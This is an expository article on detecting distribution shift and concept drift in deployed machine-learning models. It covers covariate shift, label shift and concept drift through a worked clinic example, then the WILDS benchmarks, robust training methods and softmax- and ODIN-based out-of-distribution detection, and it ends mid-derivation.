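# Detecting distribution shift and concept drift in deployed machine-learning systems: established methods and their limits

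## How the data a deployed model sees can change

Machine learning fits a rule, the model, to past examples and then applies it to new cases. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray image, with the correct answer, or label, such as a doctor's diagnosis. People who deploy a model, or put it into service, expect the new cases to resemble the old ones. When they don't, the model still returns answers in the usual form, but more of them may be wrong. Distribution shift is the general name for such a difference between old and new data, and shift and drift detection is the attempt to notice it.

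Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, began to issue more alerts. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) says the extra alerts probably disrupted care or wasted emergency teams' time. Such decline is common, though how common depends on the field. Vela and colleagues examined 128 model-dataset combinations from several domains and found degradation over time in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review that cites this figure, warns against reading it as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate.

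### The joint distribution and the types of shift

Let X stand for the input and Y for the correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. Suppose a clinic uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, and its only input is whether the patient has a rash. X is 1 if the patient has the rash and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 if not. Of every 100 patients, 12 have both, 8 have only the rash, 8 have only the disease and 72 have neither. The joint distribution therefore consists of four probabilities, 0.12, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.72.

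There are two equivalent ways to factorise it, which González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, set side by side:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Of the clinic's patients, 20% have the rash (the input) and 60% of those are ill (the label), so 12% have both. Starting from the label gives the same 12%, because 20% of patients are ill and 60% of those have the rash. (Both calculations use 20% and 60% only because the rash and the disease are equally common here.) Starting from the input suits problems in which the input causes the label, while starting from the label suits diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms.

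Distribution shift is any difference in the joint distribution P(X,Y) between the reference data, which represent normal conditions, and the deployment data. The named types of shift differ in which factor of P(X,Y) changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" means an input variable). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs and then receives cartoons. The same labels still apply, but the training data contained no images that looked like the cartoons. The chapter also describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The start-up took its diseased samples from patients and its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age or hormone levels, but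 it would have been of little use on real patients.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of the past week's patients. An outbreak would explain this, because it makes pneumonia more common without changing how the disease looks on an X-ray.

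Concept drift here means a change over time in P(Y|X), the relation between input and correct label. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) describe a reader who follows property news while looking for a home. Articles on houses are relevant to the reader, but articles on holiday homes are not. When the reader buys a house and starts planning holidays, the correct labels swap, although the articles have not changed.

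Terminology varies between papers, so anyone comparing two papers on "drift" has to check their definitions first. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, called the inconsistent terminology "a disservice to the field" and proposed "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution. Many authors call the same thing "concept drift", including Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, and Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. *CaDrift* (2026) uses "distributional shift" as a synonym for real drift alone. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift.

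### A worked example

The clinic's classifier predicts disease for every patient with the rash and no disease for every other patient. It is right about the 60% of rash patients who are ill and the 90% of other patients who are well, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84. The table shows this classifier, unaltered, under four changes.

| Situation | Share with rash | Share with disease | Disease rate with rash | Disease rate without rash | Accuracy |
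|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Covariate shift, rash more common | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Covariate shift, rash less common | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Label shift | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Concept drift | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

A change in which patients family doctors refer to the clinic could cause covariate shift, which can lower or raise the classifier's accuracy. If doctors refer more people with the rash, for whom the classifier is least reliable, and the share of patients with the rash rises to 50%, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If they refer fewer and the share falls to 10%, accuracy rises to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.87.

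An outbreak that raises the share of ill patients from 20% to 50% is an example of label shift. The disease still produces a rash in 60% of those who have it, and 10% of healthy patients still have a rash. A classifier that predicts illness from a rash now has an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. It still misses 40% of ill patients, but they now make up a larger share of all patients.

Concept drift could occur if new diagnostic criteria counted only 30% of patients with the rash as ill. The mix of patients stays the same, but accuracy drops to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. Retraining would help here, because the old rule is no longer the best one: a classifier that declared everybody healthy would score 0.86. In the other three rows, the rash rule is still the best possible using the rash alone, so a retrained classifier would make the same predictions. That result depends on the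 numbers in this example. If the outbreak grew until more than about 69% of patients were ill, even a patient without the rash would more likely be ill than well, and the best rule would be to predict disease for everyone.

The table also shows that these types of shift can overlap. In the outbreak, the disease rate among patients with the rash rises from 0.60 to 0.86, although the disease itself has not changed. González and colleagues argue that label shift normally changes P(Y|X) in this way. Strictly, then, an outbreak is both a label shift and a concept drift, but "label shift" is the more informative name as long as P(X|Y) has not changed. Covariate shift and label shift can also coincide when the input fully determines the label.

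Unlabelled data are also not always enough to tell which type of shift has occurred. The outbreak raises the share of patients with a rash to 35%, but a change in referrals could do the same. Accuracy would be 0.75 after the outbreak and 0.795 after the change in referrals. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states the general result that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two types. Concept drift is even harder to identify, because if the inputs don't change, unlabelled data contain no sign of it.

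Real changes often mix the types. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, reports the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a combined form that arises when one follows the other. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of deployed clinical systems, sorts performance change into drift over time, drift in the patient population and drift caused by workflow, for instance when data arrive later than before or a recorded field changes meaning. These categories can overlap, and they classify changes by their source, whereas the factorisations classify them by their effect on the probabilities. A new scanner or form could in principle affect any of those probabilities.

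### Abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring change

Cerqueira and colleagues describe a drift by the points at which it starts and finishes, which coincide when the drift is abrupt. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, which immediately changes what the readings mean. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give another example, the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on consumer behaviour.

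Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist while the new one slowly takes over. For example, a reader whose interest moves from houses to holiday homes may keep going back to houses for some weeks. Cerqueira and colleagues simulate this by raising the probability that a case comes from the new distribution linearly from 0 at the start of the drift to 1 at its end.

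Gradual and incremental drift can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the clinic's doctors switch to the new diagnostic criteria one by one, which is gradual drift. Halfway through, 45% of patients with the rash receive the diagnosis and the classifier's accuracy is 0.81. The halfway figures would be the same if the drift were incremental, with all the doctors tightening their criteria together in small steps. Only a comparison between individual doctors would distinguish the two.

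Recurring change brings back an earlier distribution. Seasons are the usual cause. A shop's recommendation system that learned its customers' habits in December, for example, will still recommend Santa hats in spring. Lu and colleagues note that research on recurring change concentrates on finding the stored model that best matches the returning conditions, while research on other patterns of change concentrates on limiting the fall in accuracy and recovering quickly.

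A single anomalous reading is an outlier, not drift, and Gama and colleagues list telling the two apart among the field's main difficulties. Gradual change can also make drift harder to detect. In experiments by Cerqueira and colleagues, most detectors did worse on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones.

### False alarms, missed changes, delay and AUROC

A false alarm is a flag raised when nothing relevant has changed. A missed change is one the detector fails to flag in the time allowed. Detection delay is the time, or number of samples, between a change and the first alarm after it. Evaluators have to decide how late an alarm can come and still count. Cerqueira and colleagues accept any alarm between the start of a drift and a fixed number of cases after its end, and treat the rest as false. They average the delay over only the drifts the detector caught, so a detector that catches one easy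 drift quickly and misses nine others can still have a short average delay.

These measures trade off against each other. Suppose the clinic eventually learns every patient's true diagnosis, counts the classifier's errors in each successive window of 100 patients, and raises an alarm when there are more than 20. In normal conditions, the expected count is 16, and it exceeds 20 by chance in about 11% of windows. After the concept drift, the expected count is 22, and each window has about a 63% chance of triggering the alarm. If the clinic raises the limit to 25, false alarms occur in fewer than 1% of windows, but the chance of catching the drift in any one window falls to about 20%, and the average delay grows from roughly 160 patients to roughly 500. Larger windows would separate the two conditions better, but the clinic would have to wait longer for each count.

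For a method that gives each case a score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If two abnormal cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the abnormal case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so an operator who has to choose one cannot use the AUROC to work out how many false alarms it will produce.

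### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers use benchmarks to test whether a model still performs well on changed data. They collect labelled data from new conditions, such as hospitals that contributed nothing to the training, and measure the model's accuracy there. The accuracy column of the table shows results of this kind. The clinic can use them to estimate how much accuracy the model would lose under a given shift, but not to detect a shift when it happens.

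Out-of-distribution detectors score how unfamiliar each input is, one input at a time, and flag the input if its score crosses a threshold. In the clinic, they would have nothing to flag under any of the four changes, because every patient either has the rash or lacks it, and both are common in the reference data.

Two-sample tests compare a window of new data with the reference data. Lu and colleagues point out that a single case carries too little information about the overall distribution, but a hundred cases may carry enough. Normally about 20 patients in 100 have the rash, with a standard deviation of 4, so a batch of 100 with only 10 rashes would look suspicious. A test on the inputs could therefore detect the covariate shift that improved accuracy, but it would miss the concept drift that reduced it.

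The direct way to check whether a model's error has risen is to compare its predictions with the true labels as they come in, which works only if the labels arrive in time. Otherwise, the error has to be estimated without them, and the estimate depends on assumptions about what kind of shift has taken place.

Which changes matter depends on the purpose of detecting them. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) distinguish keeping a model accurate from monitoring a system. An engineer monitoring a production line wants to know about any change, even one that doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, because it may indicate a fault.

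In a benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, whether it was better to monitor a classifier's errors or its inputs depended on how the data changed. They ranked 14 detectors, including two versions of a method called ABCD, one monitoring errors and the other inputs. When they abruptly shuffled the order of the input features, the input version ranked first on every dataset and the error version had an average rank of 3.9. When they abruptly relabelled one class as another and left the inputs unchanged, the error version had an average rank of 3.6 and the input version 13.1.

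## What the WILDS benchmark and its successors measure

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for measuring how much a model's performance drops on data from new places, times or groups of people. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) introduced it because the datasets widely used at the time had either no distribution shift or an artificial one, such as handwritten digits in new colours. Models that are robust to artificial shifts are not always robust to real ones.

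Researchers train a model on one part of a WILDS dataset and score its predictions on another part that differs in a known way. They can use these scores to rank models and training methods, but WILDS doesn't test shift detectors, so it doesn't measure false alarms, missed changes or detection delays.

### Domains and the two problem types

Each example in WILDS has an input, a label and a domain, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of domains. If P_d is the joint distribution within domain d, and q_d and r_d are that domain's shares of the training and test data, then

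P_train(X,Y) = Σ q_d · P_d(X,Y)

P_test(X,Y) = Σ r_d · P_d(X,Y)

Only each domain's share of the data differs between training and testing. In domain generalisation, the test domains, such as new hospitals or cameras, are absent from the training data. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the proportions change, and the usual score is the model's performance on its worst group. Five of the datasets test domain generalisation, one tests subpopulation shift and four combine them. Neither problem corresponds to a single type of shift from the previous section, since a new hospital, for example, can change how slides look, how common tumours are, or both.

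The table gives the original results for standard training. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue | Hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
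| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict laboratory results for molecules | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Locate heads of wheat | Places and times | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | Accuracy, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Years and regions | Accuracy, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
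| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewers | Accuracy, 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete program code | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Every WILDS dataset shows a drop in performance because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with one. They also tested how well models predict ratings from Amazon reviews in other product categories or later years, and from Yelp reviews by new users, but left out many of these shifts because performance fell only modestly. The drops on the ten WILDS datasets therefore don't show how often real shifts do harm.

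### Choosing a fair comparison

The size of a gap depends on how in-distribution performance is measured. The easiest measure is the model's score on fresh data from the training domains. Koh and colleagues object that this mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the data in the test domains. If wheat grows more densely in the test regions, for example, its heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on those regions would score lower.

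The clinic in the previous section had the same problem. When the rash became more common, the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.75, but retraining would not have raised it. The clinic would find a 9-point gap if it compared the classifier's accuracy on new and old patients, but no gap if it compared the old classifier with a retrained one on the new patients.

Ideally, researchers would train one model on the training domains and another on the test domains, then score both on the same test data. No WILDS dataset has enough test-domain data for that. For RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues instead replaced some of the training data with data from the test domains and scored the resulting models on the remaining test data. These models did well, so harder test data alone did not cause the original models' low scores.

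The other datasets use weaker comparisons. For iWildCam and Py150, the in-distribution score comes from the training domains. This is reasonable because both datasets have many domains, split at random, so the training and test domains should be about equally difficult. Camelyon17 uses the same comparison but has only five hospitals. For CivilComments and Amazon, the in-distribution score is the overall average, so the gap measures how unevenly a model performs across groups, and it can be large even if nothing has changed since training.

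One rejected dataset, which records police stops in New York, shows why the comparison matters. The task is to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon has one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training models on just those groups and locations did not help, so Koh and colleagues concluded that noisier data, rather than distribution shift, caused the gap.

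### Tumour slides, camera traps and satellite images

Camelyon17 contains 455,954 small square images cut from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue. The model predicts whether the centre of each image contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies data for choosing between versions of the model, and a fifth supplies the test data. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists 302,436 images for training, 34,904 for choosing between versions, 85,054 for the test, and 33,560 from the training hospitals for the in-distribution check. Half the images show tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Earlier research suggests that the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

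With standard training, accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new one, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points between training runs. The drop in accuracy also depends on the hospital. When the 2026 paper repeated the standard training, accuracy was 96.6% on unseen images from the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals.

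iWildCam consists of 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. The model chooses among 182 species, and the test photos come from cameras that contributed nothing to the training. Cameras differ in light, angle and vegetation, and also in which animals pass them. The score, macro F1, combines two things for each species: how many of its photos the model finds and how many of the model's identifications are correct. It then averages over species with equal weight, so mistakes on a rare animal cost as much as mistakes on a common one. Standard training scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones.

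In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), models classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions, and it fell from 48.6% to 32.3%. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy differed little between regions until the model was tested on later years. A test on new images from the training years would therefore not have revealed the regional gap.

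### Training methods meant to withstand shift

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training examples and ignores which domain they came from. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use that information.

CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's last-layer activations. The penalty is meant to make slides from all hospitals produce similar activations, so that differences in staining no longer affect the prediction.

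Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises internal features if the best way to turn them into a prediction differs between domains. This penalty should make the model rely less on a colour that goes with tumours at one hospital but not at another.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error in the domain where the model does worst, instead of the average error. It gives that domain's examples more weight during training.

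| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

CivilComments was the only dataset on which the methods clearly helped. Its worst group is a minority in the training data, so giving that group extra weight helps, though its accuracy of 70.0% is still far below the average of 92.2%. CORAL and IRM gained there only because the WILDS implementation also trained the model on more examples from the minority group. On the other nine datasets, the three methods mostly matched standard training or did worse. On Camelyon17, scores varied so much between runs that even CORAL's 11-point deficit is uncertain.

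### Scores with large pretrained models

These results from 2020 and 2021 describe networks that are now old. Many researchers have since turned to models pretrained on very large collections of images. One of the most common, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from images and their captions. It can classify an image "zero-shot", meaning without further training, by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes.

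Broad pretraining is not enough by itself. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a smaller version of CLIP, tested zero-shot, scored 9.7 on iWildCam, 14.5% in the worst region on FMoW, and 50.1% on Camelyon17, which is no better than guessing. All three scores are well below the results of standard training in 2020.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained model on the dataset itself, gives much better scores. *AutoFT* (2024) fine-tuned a large version of CLIP and beat the previous best results by 6.0 points on iWildCam and 1.5 points on FMoW. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a list of published results, gives the earlier iWildCam record as 46, so the new one would be about 52, higher than the 47.0 that the original model scored on familiar cameras.

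However, fine-tuning improves accuracy on familiar data but often reduces it under shift, as Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They broke CLIP's internal activations down into separate features and found that only 19% of the original features remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, a common remedy, preserved 43%.

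For tumour slides, pretraining on pathology images has made a large difference. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) compared eight pretrained models on Camelyon17. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of hospitals, it trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings from one hospital and tested it at the other. The AUROC for telling tumour from normal tissue ranged from 0.849 for CLIP to 0.995 for Virchow2, a pathology model. These figures are not comparable with the original 70.3% because the metric and the hospital split differ. However, an AUROC of 0.995 means that a change of hospital barely affects how well the best model separates the two classes, whereas the network that *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* trained from scratch in the same year lost 18 to 29 points of accuracy.

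Pretraining also makes it harder to know which domains are new to a model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test domain. If the pretraining data contained slides stained like the test hospital's, the test no longer measures how well the model performs on an unfamiliar stain.

### Adding unlabelled data and time

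A hospital that adopts a model usually has plenty of its own slides but no labels for them. The WILDS 2.0 update added unlabelled data of this kind and left the labelled data and scores unchanged. WILDS's *Get started* page lists unlabelled images from the training, validation and test hospitals for Camelyon17, additional unlabelled photos for iWildCam, and none for RxRx1. The developers tried methods that make activations similar across domains, train a model on its own predictions, or pretrain on the unlabelled data, and found limited benefits.

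Wild-Time, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, measures how well models perform as data changes over time. Its five dated datasets include yearbook portraits, hospital records and news headlines. Researchers either train a model on everything before a cut-off and test it on what follows, or update it period by period, testing it each time on the periods ahead. Performance was on average about 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period, and none of the existing methods closed the gap. Like WILDS, Wild-Time evaluates a model's predictions rather than a method's ability to detect shift.

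### Does accuracy under shift follow ordinary accuracy?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100% to make differences between models there easier to see. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved its point along the line but rarely away from it.

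On FMoW, a straight line relating models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data accounted for 98.4% of the variation between models. On iWildCam, it accounted for 88.1% among pretrained models but only 53.6% among models trained from scratch. Models usually still lose accuracy under shift, but where the line holds, the model that does best on familiar data will probably also do best on the new data, and special robust training adds little.

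Camelyon17 was a clear exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The new hospital's slides can therefore be classified accurately, but a model that does well at the familiar hospitals may be useless there. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and varying the training images more heavily only reduced it.

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel and colleagues, 2022), a later large-scale comparison, found no case in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) disputes this, reporting such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In those cases, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data could mean choosing one of the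 worst on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation, which is that wrong or noisy data, combined with many irrelevant input features, can be enough to reverse the relationship. It also proves a lower bound on the resulting error for a simple linear classifier.

So whether the line holds depends on the dataset and the collection of models. Checking whether it holds for a new hospital requires testing several models on labelled data from that hospital.

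### Does tuning explain the reported gains?

Many papers had reported training methods that beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) under shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that the comparisons were unfair, because each paper used its own datasets, networks and way of choosing the final model. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine training methods and three rules for choosing a model. A careful implementation of ERM matched the best published results.

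Model selection matters because most robust methods have settings to adjust, such as the strength of CORAL's penalty. A researcher who tries twenty strengths and reports the one that scores best on the test domain has used labels that a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

The WILDS results on new domains match DomainBed's, even though the data are very different, but the two benchmarks differ on how best to choose a model. In DomainBed, choosing by performance on familiar domains led to better results than choosing by performance on a separate unfamiliar one. In WILDS, using the unfamiliar domain worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest this may be because WILDS has many similar domains, such as hundreds of cameras, while DomainBed has a few very different ones, such as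 cartoons and photos. If they are right, the better way to choose a model for deployment depends on how closely the available validation data resemble the settings where it will be used.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does well on many benchmarks because those benchmarks leave out the shifts that would hurt it. They focus on spurious correlations, patterns that help in the training data but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model meant to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model relied on the tube.

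A benchmark can fail to reveal this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose model A finds 80% of collapsed lungs from the lung alone. Model B also uses the chest tube that treats the condition, and finds 95% of cases with a tube and 55% of cases without. At the training hospital, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, so model B finds 87% of cases. At a second hospital, 70% have a tube, and model B finds 83%. A benchmark made from these two hospitals would show accuracy on the line and favour model B. Model A does better only where fewer than 62.5% of cases have a tube. Undiagnosed patients don't have one yet, so model B finds only 55% of their collapsed lungs.

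*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a benchmark can expose a model that relies on a misleading correlation only if that correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the test data. When the correlation reverses, the benchmark does not show strong "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found strong accuracy on the line in most of them. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

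*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) gives a counterexample from wildlife monitoring. Animals in iWildCam photos are often blurred, hidden or camouflaged, so the habitat behind them helps to identify the species. A model that relies on habitat would fail if someone swapped the animals of Kenya and Guatemala, but that is unlikely to happen. Guarding against it can make the model worse on new cameras, which is the change users face. Whether a correlation is spurious thus depends on where the model will be used. Habitat is a reasonable clue in camera-trap photos, but a model that has to find undiagnosed patients shouldn't rely on the chest tube.

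Even when models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on a dataset's shifted test data overall, the average may hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of common benchmarks for groups of similar examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the test data. Because the method selects for these groups, it cannot show how often a deployed model will encounter them, but groups that large are hard to dismiss as rare exceptions.

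### What this offers someone monitoring a live system

A hospital considering a tumour classifier can use Camelyon17 to compare candidates and to estimate roughly how much accuracy might drop at a new hospital. The estimate is rough because the data come from five hospitals, and accuracy at the two held-out ones differs by 11 points in the 2026 repeat of standard training. To measure a classifier's accuracy on its own slides, the hospital needs labels for some of them.

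Benchmark results are little help in setting a detector's alarm threshold. Since every WILDS test set contains a harmful shift, a detector that always raised the alarm would be right every time. A proper test also needs long periods without change, and changes that do no harm. Fixed test sets also don't show how quickly errors build up. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, argues that when a fixed model runs in a changing environment, its error should be studied over the whole course of deployment. Under certain smoothness assumptions, Landers proves a limit on how much the error can fluctuate, which depends on how fast the model's output changes as the inputs drift. For instance, if a scanner's images slowly become brighter, a model whose output hardly depends on brightness is safe, but one whose output depends strongly on it may steadily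 get worse.

Researchers can also use shifted datasets to test methods that estimate accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models for this purpose. A model's robustness is a poor guide to how well it supports monitoring. Koyun examined calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a classifier transferred badly to new data, with an AUROC below about 0.85, training it on more labels from the original source usually worsened its calibration on the new data. Monitoring based on the model's confidence could then be unreliable.

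*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) used WILDS data to compare how well models classify images from known classes and how well they detect images from outside them. On iWildCam, training CLIP-based models on a few examples of each species made them much better at identifying those species, but the same models without that training were better at detecting images that belonged to none of the known classes.

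## Flagging single inputs: softmax scores and ODIN

A camera-trap classifier trained on 182 species will assign one of them to every photo, even when the animal belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detectors, which score inputs one at a time, are meant to flag such photos. Inputs from the same distribution as the reference data are called "normal", and all others are called "foreign". The simplest detectors use numbers the classifier already computes, so they need no retraining or second model.

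### The maximum softmax probability

The last layer of a neural-network classifier gives each class a number, called its logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits f_1, …, f_N of N classes into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the top logit from 2 to 3 raises the top probability to 0.84, because the exponential function grows quickly. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. They always add up to 1, even if the input belongs to none of the classes.

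Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. An input with a low maximum is more likely to be OOD. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their baseline as hard to beat.

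A classifier's top softmax probability is a poor absolute measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored higher. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photos from photos of scenes was 0.95.

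Softmax scores worked less well when the foreign inputs resembled the normal ones. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics had an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting posts on five other topics. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text reached 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

### ODIN step by step

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the maximum softmax probability but changed how they computed it. Their method, ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), has five steps:

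1. Run the image x through the network, divide every logit by a number T, called the temperature, and apply the softmax function. The highest probability is the score S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S, which shows how a small change to each pixel value would change the score.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score. This gives a new image, x̃.
4. Run x̃ through the network and compute S(x̃; T).
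5. Flag the image as foreign if S(x̃; T) is at or below a threshold δ.

The two formulas are

S(x; T) = max_i exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The two minus signs in the second formula cancel, so the change raises the score. With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN reduces to the maximum softmax probability. The classifier still predicts from the original image, so its accuracy stays the same. ODIN takes more computation because each image needs a gradient and a second pass through the network.

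### Why a high temperature helps

Let Δ_i be the gap between the highest logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest term gives

S(x; T) = 1 / Σ_i exp(−Δ_i/T)

When T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to 1 − Δ_i/T + Δ_i²/(2T²), the first terms of its Taylor expansion. Therefore

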